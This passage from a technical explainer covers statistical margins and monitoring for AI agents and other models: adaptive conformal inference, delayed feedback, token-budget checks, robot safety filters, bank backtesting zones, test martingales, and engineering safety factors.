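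Much of this early weakness comes from the starting point. Gibbs and Candès prove a similar bound for their version, (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT), where α₁ is the first working level, and argue that improving it much requires an assumption about how good that first level is. An operator who fears exceedances more than idle time can therefore start the margin at the full 60 minutes. It can then rise by only another 1.8, so by the sum above, the number of exceedances can be at most 0.9 more than 10% of the number of jobs. That limits exceedances to ten in the first 100 jobs, whatever the errors are. The drawback is a long period of excess slack, since the margin needs 220 jobs without an exceedance to come down to 16 minutes.

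The guarantee covers only the average over the whole run, so it is weak for an operator who cares about particular jobs or weeks. It also doesn't limit the size of the margin. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, note that most work on ACI proves coverage but doesn't address width. They cite a proof by Srinivas that no useful guarantee about width is possible against an adversary without further assumptions. Their strategy treats the problem as a repeated game in which the operator is scored on both coverage and width. It keeps the coverage guarantee for any data and gives narrower margins when the data are closer to exchangeable. An operator can therefore get the right exceedance rate without assumptions, but can be guaranteed a small margin only if the errors are fairly regular.

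### Choosing the step size

The coverage bound is a poor guide to the step size because larger steps always make it tighter. With η at 60 minutes, the bound falls to 2/T, or 0.02 after 100 jobs. But the margin would jump by 54 minutes after each exceedance and fall by 6 after each job without one. It could easily cycle from nearly an hour down to nothing and back while producing one exceedance every ten jobs, which is exactly the target rate.

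Gibbs and Candès found that if the step is too small, the adaptive method performs much like the non-adaptive one. They chose 0.005 because it gave fairly stable levels that still followed the shifts in their data. The ideal level at any moment is the one that would give exactly the target rate. Their theory suggests a step proportional to the square root of how far that level moves from one case to the next. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) gives the best step, γ, as the square root of twice the average movement. If the ideal level moves by 0.02 percentage points per job, γ is √0.0004, or 0.02. Nobody observes the ideal level, so the formula is more useful as a rule of thumb that the step should double if errors drift four times as fast.

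Adapting the margin makes forecast ranges worse when the error distribution is stable. El Halabi and Brandt simulated independent errors from an unchanging distribution and scored each forecast range by its width plus a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. Raising the step size γ from 0.001 to 0.128 worsened the score by about 7%, from about 4.15 to 4.43. Coverage did not improve, and at the largest step size it fell below 89%, against a target of 90%.

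A step in minutes also has to suit the size of the errors. A 2-minute step that is sensible for 20-minute overruns is too small to help with ten-hour ones. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* describes the usual remedy, which is to set the step to a constant times the range of recent errors. If the last 50 errors ran from 0 to 40 minutes, a constant of 0.05 gives a step of 2 minutes, and the step grows when the errors do.

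Another option is to shrink the step over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that suitable schedules keep the long-run coverage guarantee for arbitrary errors. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, the margin also converges to the best fixed value. With a constant step, the margin never converges. The paper shows that even in this easy case it becomes meaningless infinitely often, covering either everything or nothing. In the overnight example, 80 quiet jobs in a row would reduce a 16-minute margin to zero, and with independent draws any possible run eventually occurs. The paper also reports that decaying steps gave more stable margins on real time series.

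However, shrinking the steps slows the response to late changes. Suppose a provider replaces the model and the margin is suddenly 20 minutes too small. With a step of 2 minutes, the margin recovers after 12 exceedances in a row. If the step has shrunk to 0.2 minutes, recovery takes 112 exceedances in a row. An operator who hears about the replacement can restart the schedule, but providers don't always announce such changes.

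### Combining step sizes and forecasting the error

An operator who can't decide on a step size can run several at once. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the follow-up to the original ACI paper, does this by giving more weight to the step sizes that have recently worked well. Small steps gain influence in calm periods and large ones after a sudden change. The operator no longer has to guess the speed of drift, but must choose how quickly the weights should change.

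Conformal PID control adds two more terms. Its name comes from the PID controllers that engineers use to hold a furnace at a set temperature or a car at a set speed. Its full rule is

q(t+1) = g(t) + η(e(t) − α) + r(total surplus so far),

where the total surplus is the number of exceedances minus αt. The middle term is the response to the latest outcome. If g(t) is simply the current margin and r is zero, the rule is the one in the table.

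The term r responds to the accumulated surplus. If 16 of the first 100 jobs were exceedances and the target was 10, the surplus is 6, and r keeps the margin higher until the surplus falls. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) gives the usual choice of r, a tangent function that stays small when the surplus is small and rises to infinity as the surplus approaches a limit.

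The term g(t) is a forecast of how large a margin the next job will need, made by a second model trained on past errors. If the agent is slow every Monday because a weekly clean-up has deleted its stored files, the simple rule widens the margin on Monday night, but Tuesday's jobs don't need the wider margin. A forecasting model can learn the pattern and widen the margin before Monday. This works only while the pattern lasts, and a poor forecaster makes the margin fluctuate needlessly.

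### Outcomes that arrive late

All of these rules use the outcome of the previous job to set the next margin, but the operator often doesn't know that outcome yet. For example, if the operator runs one job every working day and the provider's bill arrives a week after each job, the operator learns the cost of job 1 only in time to set the margin for job 6.

El Halabi and Brandt analysed the rule that results if each update waits for its own outcome. A delay of τ jobs then splits the procedure into τ interleaved sequences. With a delay of five, the level for job 6 depends on job 1 and the level for job 7 on job 2, so the first sequence consists of jobs 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second of jobs 2, 7, 12 and so on. Each is an ordinary ACI run with a fifth of the outcomes, so the long-run guarantee still holds but takes longer to become useful. If every sequence starts at the same level, the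 bound is τ times as large. In the overnight example, it would grow from 31/T to 155/T, and the operator would need 5,000 jobs to get the precision that 1,000 gave before.

An operator can avoid most of this loss by keeping a single margin and updating it whenever an outcome comes in. The proof above needs only a small change. After the margin passes B, up to τ outcomes from earlier jobs may still raise it, so its range has length B + τη instead of B + η. With a five-job delay the bound is 70/(2T), or 35/T, which is hardly worse than without the delay. But the margin can overshoot, because it may rise several times in response to jobs that all used the same outdated margin.

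The usefulness of late feedback also depends on how long bad spells last. An outcome that arrives five jobs late can still help if slow networks typically affect twenty jobs in a row, but if they affect only three, the correction arrives after the spell has ended and only widens the margin for normal jobs. El Halabi and Brandt express this as the ratio of the delay to the "memory" of the errors, which is the number of steps over which the errors' correlation falls to about 37%. They simulated series of 7,000 errors with delays from 1 to 40 steps and compared scores for series with short and long memories.

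The ratio predicted performance very well when the errors persisted, so that a high error tended to follow a high one. Plotting the scores against the ratio instead of the raw delay reduced the scatter between series by about 79%. The reduction was 46% when the size of the errors persisted but not their sign, and between 9% and 27% when the errors switched at random between two regimes. For errors that persisted, the best step size was large when the delay was much shorter than the memory. The best step size dropped sharply as the delay and the memory became equal, often to the smallest value tested.

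With a memory of about 100 steps and a delay of one, the score was about 2.3, much better than the 4.15 for independent errors with the same overall spread. But coverage in that region was only 83% to 86%, so part of the gain came from margins that were too narrow. El Halabi and Brandt also picked the best step size for each setting after seeing the results, so an operator who has to choose in advance should expect to do worse.

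The delay also affects margins that scale with difficulty. In the simulations with calm and turbulent spells, scaling the margin by the current level of turbulence generally helped when the delay was shorter than the memory. When the delay was about three times the memory, scaling did harm because the turbulence had changed by the time the forecast came due. This happened even though the simulated operator knew the current level exactly.

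They also simulated sudden jumps. When the average error moved by four standard deviations, coverage took 102 steps to recover with a delay of one, 131 with a delay of five and 114 with a delay of 40. Longer delays made the drop in coverage deeper but not consistently longer, probably in part because larger step sizes were chosen for them. Recovery was measured on coverage averaged over the last 100 steps, so a cluster of misses lowers the average for about 100 steps even if the margin has already adjusted. The recovery times are therefore a better guide to how long an operator's dashboard would show poor coverage than to how long the margin was wrong.

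In all of this work, every outcome arrives eventually, but in practice some never do. For example, when a system refuses a job because its predicted cost is too high, the job's real cost is never observed.

### Token limits for AI agents

*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes software that checks each step of an AI agent before it runs. The software predicts how many tokens the step will use, adds a margin, and allows the step only if the total fits the remaining budget. To test the margins, Besanson replayed 42,028 replies from public ChatGPT conversations, using only their token counts, and predicted the length of each reply from the length of the text before it.

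When the logged and new conversations were of the same kind, the coverage of a split conformal margin differed from its 95% target by only 0.15 percentage points. Besanson then applied a margin set on short conversations to long ones, with a 90% target. The fixed margin covered 98.8% of the replies, while an adaptive margin, corrected after each outcome with γ = 0.02, covered 90.0%.

The shift in this test made the fixed margin too cautious, so an operator using it would have refused steps that fit within the budget. The adaptive margin therefore saved budget rather than preventing overruns. Its 90.0% coverage is less impressive than it looks, because the bound by Gibbs and Candès keeps average coverage within about 0.16 percentage points of the target over the test's 29,314 replies, whatever the data. The result confirms that the software applied the rule correctly. To judge the benefit,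 an operator would need to know how many tokens each margin held in reserve. Live agents could also behave differently from replayed chats, because a refused step changes what the agent does next.

### Robots with learned safety filters

Robots often produce many outcomes per second, far more than overnight jobs do, so an adaptive margin can be corrected more often. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies ACI to a controller that switches to a cautious backup when a neural network's safety rating is too low. Tabbara and colleagues gave the same kind of controller a fixed margin. The new method, ACoFi, logs how much the network overrated the safety of each action, judged by the network's revised estimate one step later, and requires a higher rating when these errors grow. An infinite margin is practical here because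 it means switching to the backup.

They compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold in two simulations, with a target exceedance rate of 20% in the first. There, a simple car had to avoid two obstacles while random disturbances affected its speed, its steering or both. The figures are averages over 16 runs of roughly 600 steps:

| Condition | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed | Backup steps, ACoFi |
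|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The second simulation was harder, with movable obstacles and camera images as the only input. Over 1,000 steps, the fixed threshold allowed 140 unsafe steps on average, while ACoFi, with its target set to 10%, allowed 20. The car reached 0.80 goals per run with ACoFi and 1.16 with the fixed threshold. With no filter, it reached 5.92 goals but took 287 unsafe steps.

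These results favour adaptation, with two reservations. The team tuned the fixed threshold by hand to a small value, so the comparison does not show that ACoFi would beat a fixed margin based on past errors. "Unsafe" also means that the learned network gave a low rating, so the comparison measures safety using the same network whose errors are in question.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how an adaptive margin can fail. Its robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. In one simulation, a car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's logged error stayed at zero for several steps because the network's rating and its revised rating were wrong in the same way. The margin did not widen, and the car crashed. An adaptive margin can respond only to logged errors, so the log has to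 compare predictions with observations, not with other predictions from the same model.

Their own method logs the distance between the state the world model predicted and the state the robot then inferred from its cameras. ACI turns these distances into a radius around the next predicted state, and the filter evaluates the action by the worst state within that radius. The error rose at once in the slippery zone, and the backup steered the car away in time.

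Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded successes and failures under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs with four filters. All the filters prevented many failures under normal conditions. When the tomato was jerked out of the pan, ACoFi rescued few failing runs, while Cao and Bansal's filter and one that avoids unfamiliar states both rescued many. When the camera images were out of date, the next-best filter rescued half as many runs as Cao and Bansal's.

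The guarantee for this method is much weaker than the one for plain ACI. Cao and Bansal cap the radius because a very large one would include states that make no physical sense, and they set the cap from a log of earlier runs. With a cap, the margin can no longer grow until exceedances stop, and the proof again requires exchangeability between the new run and the logged ones. For the settings used on the real arm, the guarantee is that, with 75% probability, the error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance for short runs. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, that allowance is 11 percentage points. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The radius grows only after the world model has been visibly wrong, so the correction helps only if the first errors come early enough for the backup to act.

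## The case for a margin that stands until a monitor raises an alarm

If the operator corrects the margin after every outcome, it keeps moving even when the errors have not drifted, and in El Halabi and Brandt's simulations that movement made the forecast ranges worse. Planners also get a different allowance every night, and nobody is alerted when the agent changes. The operator can instead treat the margin as a claim, for example that at most 10% of jobs will overrun their reservation, and keep testing it. The margin stays where it is while the outcomes are consistent with the claim. When the outcomes are no longer consistent with it, the operator takes a step agreed in advance. The step is agreed in advance because people can usually find a reason to call a bad month exceptional.

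### How supervisors test a bank's loss forecasts

Bank supervisors have used a scheme of this kind since the 1990s. A bank may calculate the capital it must hold against trading losses from its own model, but only while the model passes a test. Every day the model forecasts a *value at risk*, a one-day loss that actual losses should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, defines an exception as a day on which the loss is larger than the forecast. Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and the count sets the factor by which they multiply the modelled capital requirement:

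| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The rules for counting exceptions are strict. A day with a missing loss or forecast counts as an exception. A bank may disregard an exception only if it holds separate capital against the cause, that capital exceeds the loss, and the supervisor does not object. The bank also counts twice, once with its actual losses and once with the losses it would have made on unchanged positions, and the larger count applies. The second count is included because the forecast assumes unchanged positions. An operator has the same mismatch between forecast and outcome when someone enlarges a job after the agent has forecast its running time.

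The zone boundaries come from the binomial distribution, which the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates for 250 independent days. If true coverage is 99%, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. This gives 8.1% for no exceptions, 20.5% for one and 25.7% for two. Adding up the probabilities, an accurate model has four or fewer exceptions 89.2% of the time and five or fewer 95.9% of the time. The amber zone starts at the first count where this total reaches 95%, which is five, and the red zone starts where it reaches 99.99%, which is ten.

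With a single cut-off, a supervisor could reject an accurate model or accept an inaccurate one, and making one mistake rarer makes the other more common:

| Reject at | Accurate model rejected | 98% coverage accepted | 97% coverage accepted | 95% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

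A cut-off at five exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 12.8% of models with only 97% coverage. No cut-off keeps both error rates low for all the inaccurate models that matter. The Committee therefore decided against a single cut-off and created the amber zone, where a bank keeps its model but holds more capital. With only a year of data, a model with 98% coverage still ends up in the green zone 44% of the time, even though its exception rate is twice what it should be.

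The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring the model back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If daily results are normally distributed, the 99th percentile is about 1.13 times the 98th, and raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 is also a 13% increase. Ten exceptions suggest 96% coverage, for which the normal distribution gives a factor of 1.33, and the multiplier rises by the same factor, from 1.50 to 2.00. Extreme trading losses may be more common than under a normal distribution, and restoring 99% coverage would then take a larger increase. The Basel Committee says this concern influenced the increments, although they are very close to what the normal distribution gives.

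An operator can derive zones for other logs in the same way. For 100 overnight jobs with a 90% target, the amber zone starts at 15 exceedances and the red zone at 23. A margin that really covers 90% of jobs reaches at least the amber zone 7.3% of the time, and one that covers only 80% stays below it 8.0% of the time.

### Exceedances that cluster

The zones depend only on the total number of exceedances, not when they occur. In the five weeks of overnight jobs described earlier, eight of the ten exceedances fell in week 5, yet ten in 100 is well inside the green zone. The economist Peter Christoffersen published a test for such clustering in 1998. The Basel Committee lets banks add other statistical tests but does not require this one.

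Christoffersen's test compares how often an exceedance follows another exceedance with how often one follows a job without an exceedance. If exceedances are independent, the two shares should be about equal. Suppose the two exceedances in weeks 1 to 4 were isolated and the eight in week 5 came in two runs of four, with none on the first or last job of the log. An exceedance then followed 6 of the 10 exceedances but only 4 of the 89 other jobs that had a successor. The statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using separate probabilities for the two situations instead of a single one:

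2 × [6 ln(6/10) + 4 ln(4/10) + 4 ln(4/89) + 85 ln(85/89) − 10 ln(10/99) − 89 ln(89/99)] ≈ 18.7.

If exceedances were independent, the statistic would be above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so these are clearly clustered. However, the test uses only pairs of consecutive jobs. If the eight exceedances in week 5 had fallen on every other job, none would have directly followed another, and the statistic would have been about 2.3, even though 40% of that week's jobs would still have overrun.

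### Betting against exchangeability

The binomial zones and Christoffersen's test both assume that the operator decides in advance when to check. Checking after every job makes a false alarm much more likely. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrated this with simulated streams of up to 1,000 outcomes and a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. With one check at a fixed date, the bound had the intended error rate. Recomputing it after each new outcome soon pushed the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once above 10%. Dividing the 10% among the checks makes the bound valid again, but it then takes much longer to detect a real change.

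A *test martingale*, usually explained as a series of bets, avoids the problem. For each new job, the operator first computes a *conformal p-value*, which is roughly the share of all errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one. If 9 of 199 earlier errors are larger, the p-value lies between 9/200 and 10/200, and a random draw decides where. If the errors are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

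An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth and, before each job, bets that the p-value will be small. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple bet that multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.5 − p, where p is the p-value. This factor averages exactly 1 if exchangeability holds, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. If the errors grow, small p-values become common and the wealth rises.

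Under *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, take α = 0.05 and suppose every bettor stops on reaching 20 units. The bets are fair, so the average wealth cannot exceed 1. If more than one bettor in twenty reached 20 units, those bettors alone would push the average above 1.

Here is a short run with invented p-values, in which the provider updates the model after job 4 and the errors grow:

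| Job | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.28 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.81 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.69 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 3.63 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 5.29 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 7.52 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 11.05 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 1.44 | 15.91 |
| 13 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 22.11 |

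To keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, the operator sets the threshold at 20, and the alarm comes after job 13. The 5% limit holds even if the operator checks the wealth after every job for as long as the agent is in use. The threshold is also cautious, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates lower thresholds for a test of this kind, with which the test rejects exchangeability more often.

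The bettor has to work from the p-values alone. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that if the bets had to be fair to someone who saw all the data, the wealth could never change, so the test would detect nothing.

A bettor who always bets on large errors typically loses about 4% of the remaining wealth per job while nothing changes. After 100 jobs without a change, only about 1% is left, and the same growth in errors would raise the alarm after 22 jobs instead of nine. Prinster and colleagues therefore divide the wealth among bets on small p-values, bets on large p-values and no bet, and move it between them as p-values come in. They also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect gives a new bettor 1 unit before every job and raises the alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches a limit c. This procedure reacts faster after a long period without a change, but it has the weaker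 guarantee that at least c jobs pass, on average, before a false alarm.

An alarm from a test martingale is evidence against exchangeability, but the margin may still be large enough. If part of the wealth is bet on large p-values, shrinking errors can also set off the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, while the proportions of two categories changed. The martingales behaved similarly whether a slow change did little harm or a lot, and they reliably detected only sharp changes. When the shift was present from the first case, they did not grow, because there were no unshifted cases to compare with. Even after 100 unshifted cases, they detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points in only a small fraction of 50 runs. The wealth can also fall again some time after a change, as the new errors fill the log and stop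 looking unusual.

### Telling changed inputs from changed errors

An operator who gets an alarm wants to know whether the agent is receiving different jobs or has become worse at the same ones. WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, distinguishes the two by running two martingales at once, one that monitors only the inputs and another that monitors the prediction errors.

At first, the error monitor compares each new error with the log in the ordinary way. When the input monitor passes a threshold, WATCH trains a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. It uses the result to reweight the logged errors for the new mix of inputs, as Tibshirani and colleagues do for margins. The error monitor then tests whether the new errors fit the reweighted log. For the overnight jobs, the combinations would mean the following:

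| Input monitor | Error monitor | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Inputs changed, and reweighting is enough | More conversions, forecast as well as before |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs changed too much for reweighting | Jobs of a kind absent from the log |
| Quiet | Alarm | Relation between inputs and outcomes changed | An updated agent that takes longer on the same jobs |

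If the inputs and the relation change together, both monitors raise an alarm, so the operator could easily mistake this for a change in the inputs alone.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a US survey of medical spending, with 3,000 new cases and a harmless change in the inputs after the 500th. Coverage with an ordinary conformal margin rose above its 90% target, but the standard martingale raised an alarm anyway. With WATCH, the forecast ranges became narrower, coverage stayed on target and there was no alarm. They also tested it on small photographs with altered brightness. The standard martingale raised an alarm when the alteration was slight and more than half the photographs were untouched. WATCH raised one only at the strongest of the three levels tested, with 30% of the photographs untouched. The photograph results are averages over only five runs, compared with 200 for the survey.

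Reweighting works only if the second model can distinguish old inputs from new ones. In a simulation where a simple statistical model could not do this, coverage rose well above the target and WATCH raised an alarm. When a neural network replaced that model, WATCH adapted and raised no alarm. A poor estimate of the input change can therefore cause an alarm even if the agent is no worse.

The false-alarm guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Once reweighting starts, WATCH stops adding new cases to the log, so all later p-values depend on the same logged errors and are no longer independent. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then holds only if the log is large enough to match the true distribution of errors. They also corrected their main theorem in a later version, because the original fails when the next case depends on the order of earlier ones. In their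 counterexample, one bet gains 8.3% on average when it should gain nothing. The correction does not affect the input changes that WATCH is designed for.

### Tracking the exceedance rate itself

An operator who cares only about harmful changes can monitor the exceedance rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a way to do this with any loss that has an upper limit, such as 1 for an exceedance and 0 for any other job. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the loss before deployment and a lower confidence bound on the average loss since. The lower bound stays valid however often the operator checks it. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

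Suppose that 10% of 1,000 past jobs were exceedances, and that the operator did not use these jobs to set the margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate is below 14.3% with 97.5% confidence. If the operator tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound on the new rate passes 19.3%. If that lower bound also has 97.5% confidence, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method allows the errors to drift during deployment but requires the outcomes to be independent.

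In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits received distorted ones, and the alarm was set for a ten-point rise in its error rate. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion tested that was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the mildest to a human eye. Another experiment monitored coverage, which is how often the classifier's set of possible labels for a photograph contains the right one. The sets were designed to contain it at least 90% of the time, and the tolerance was a 5-point drop. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently lowered coverage by more than that.

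Because the method tracks the average since deployment began, a long good record delays the alarm. If the exceedance rate jumps from 10% to 40% after 1,000 jobs, the average needs about 450 more jobs to pass 19.3%, and any allowance for uncertainty lengthens the delay. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a separate test at every job and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, at least 1/δ jobs pass on average before a false alarm. An operator who wants 20,000 jobs between false alarms therefore needs a δ of 0.005%.

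Prinster and colleagues compared detection speeds after a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They gave every method a false-alarm probability of 1% and set the tolerance of the risk tracker to zero. The delays are averages over 200 runs, in number of cases:

| Data | WATCH | Standard martingale | Risk tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
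| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Both martingales were more than three times as fast as risk tracking, probably because they use the rank of every error, while the risk tracker used only whether each case was an exceedance. WATCH was no faster than the standard martingale, so its benefit is fewer needless alarms and a diagnosis. The difference in speed between martingales and risk tracking was much smaller for versions that allow occasional false alarms. With an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms, the Shiryaev–Roberts version of WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 cases on the three datasets, and risk tracking with a new test at every case took 111, 154 and 193.

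Risk tracking suits an operator who wants to ignore any change that keeps the exceedance rate within tolerance and who can wait longer for an alarm. The wait is shorter when the harm is greater. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that, for a related method, the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in loss.

### Responses to an alarm

Prinster and colleagues treat an alarm as a signal to retrain the model. An operator who rents the agent from a provider usually cannot do that, but can still widen or recalibrate the margin, restrict the agent's use, or withdraw the agent.

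Widening the margin is the fastest response, and after a false alarm it only adds some unneeded slack. The higher multipliers in the amber zone are an example of this response. An operator whose 90% margin was exceeded in 20 of the last 100 jobs could raise it to the level that only ten would have exceeded. That may be enough if the errors grew and then levelled off, but if they are still growing, the new margin will soon be too small as well.

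To recalibrate, the operator discards the errors logged before the change and sets a new margin from those logged after it. The operator needs to know roughly when the change happened, and needs a wider temporary margin until the new log is long enough for the target coverage. If the alarm was false, the operator loses good data and gets a less stable margin. If only the mix of jobs has changed, the operator can keep more of the log by reweighting the old errors.

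Restricting use makes sense when the exceedances come mostly from one kind of work. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a single trading desk loses the use of its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, within 12 months. Its capital requirement then comes from a standard formula, while other desks can keep their models. In the overnight example, the operator could return the database conversions to staff, or always reserve the full extra hour for those conversions, and leave the repairs as they are.

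Withdrawal is for cases where no workable margin would be large enough. Supervisors may forbid a bank to use its model once it is in the red zone. If an operator withdraws an agent because of a false alarm, it loses all the benefit of the agent. Withdrawal also ends the log, so the operator can no longer tell whether the agent has recovered. A trading desk that loses permission to use its model can still trade and compare the model's forecasts with its results. It can return to the model once it meets the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months and passes a separate test of the model's profit-and-loss figures. An operator can similarly keep running the agent on copies of real jobs without relying on the results.

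A test martingale lets the operator match the response to the strength of the evidence, as the zones do for banks. Under exchangeability, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, 1% of reaching 100 and 0.1% of reaching 1,000. The operator could agree in advance to widen the margin at 20, restrict use at 100 and withdraw the agent at 1,000.

These probabilities no longer hold when errors depend on each other for harmless reasons, such as a slow network. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu's (2026) monitor raised alarms in all 135 runs on real data. They conclude that operators lack a response that limits the loss when an alarm is wrong. Widening the margin up to a fixed maximum comes closest to such a response, because the operator can reverse it the next day and knows the maximum loss beforehand.

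## The case for a margin that does not rest on the log

Fixed, corrected and monitored margins all depend on errors that have already happened. That is a weakness if the first very large error is the one that does the damage. An agent may have finished 500 repairs without trouble, but its log contains nothing about what happens when the backup server fails halfway through a database conversion. Safety engineers often base the margin instead on a physical worst case, a stress test, or a factor that a designer or regulator sets.

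The Dutch coastal defences have a margin taken from a worst case. In the flood of 1953, the sea at Hoek van Holland rose to 3.85 metres above the national reference level. The Delta Commission then drew up a new safety standard. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the commission calculated that the water would have reached 5 metres that night if every contributing factor had been at its maximum at the same time. The commission also estimated from flood records that the sea would reach this level about once in 10,000 years. That figure was an extrapolation, because no tide record is nearly that long.

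An operator could do something similar by running the overnight agent on a copy of the largest database, over the slowest network and with a nearly full disk, all at once. If a job forecast to take 40 minutes takes 130, the operator reserves 130, even though no job in the log took more than 1.5 times its forecast.

### Safety factors

Where nobody can calculate or stage the worst case, engineers often use a safety factor:

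safety factor = largest load the structure can bear ÷ largest load expected in use.

A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load its designer expects. An operator who reserves 80 minutes for a job forecast to take 40 uses the same factor.

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five sources of failure that the safety factor should absorb: heavier loads than the designer foresaw, weaker materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, so past data could in principle determine that part of the factor. The other three sources are gaps in the engineers' knowledge, and a log helps much less with these because it misses any fault that no job has triggered yet.

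Toxicologists also use stipulated factors. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes how two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 1954 to set the acceptable daily intake for humans at one hundredth of a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals. Regulators still widely use this factor of 100, which is usually explained as 10 for differences between animals and humans times 10 for differences between people. For substances that may have severe effects, the factor can be as high as 5,000. Nobody knows exactly how much safety any of these factors provides, because the effects of very low doses are unknown.

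### Safety factors or failure probabilities

The main objection from statistics is that a safety factor does not determine how often a structure will fail. Suppose two bridges can each bear 100 tonnes on average and carry an average load of 50, so both have a factor of 2, and suppose strength and load are normally distributed. On the first bridge, strength and load each have a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, and the load exceeds the strength in about one case in 5,000. On the second, the standard deviations are 20 tonnes for strength and 15 for load, and the load exceeds the strength in one case in 44. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues on these grounds that no single value of the factor has engineering significance, and that the probability of failure should replace it.

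Hansson replies that engineers rarely have enough data to calculate very small probabilities. Test results often fit two kinds of distribution equally well, such as the gamma and the lognormal, that give very different probabilities for extreme values. Suppose the ratio of observed to predicted running time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of a ratio above 1.5 is 15.1% under a gamma distribution and 13.7% under a lognormal, a difference an operator could hardly detect. But the chance of a ratio above 5 is about 1 in 312,000 under the gamma and 1 in 7,400 under the lognormal.

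*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and evaluating safety measures, while safety factors are needed where no meaningful probability is available. Engineering practice also combines them. TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century* calls the current state of the art, as in the European building codes, "semi-probabilistic", with separate partial factors. *Reliability based structural design* notes that a full probabilistic analysis should in principle account for every uncertainty, yet engineers still add other requirements, such as robustness.

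### Doubt about the log itself

Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a rough correction from outside the calculation. Their subject is catastrophic risks, such as the feared dangers of particle accelerators. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

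P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

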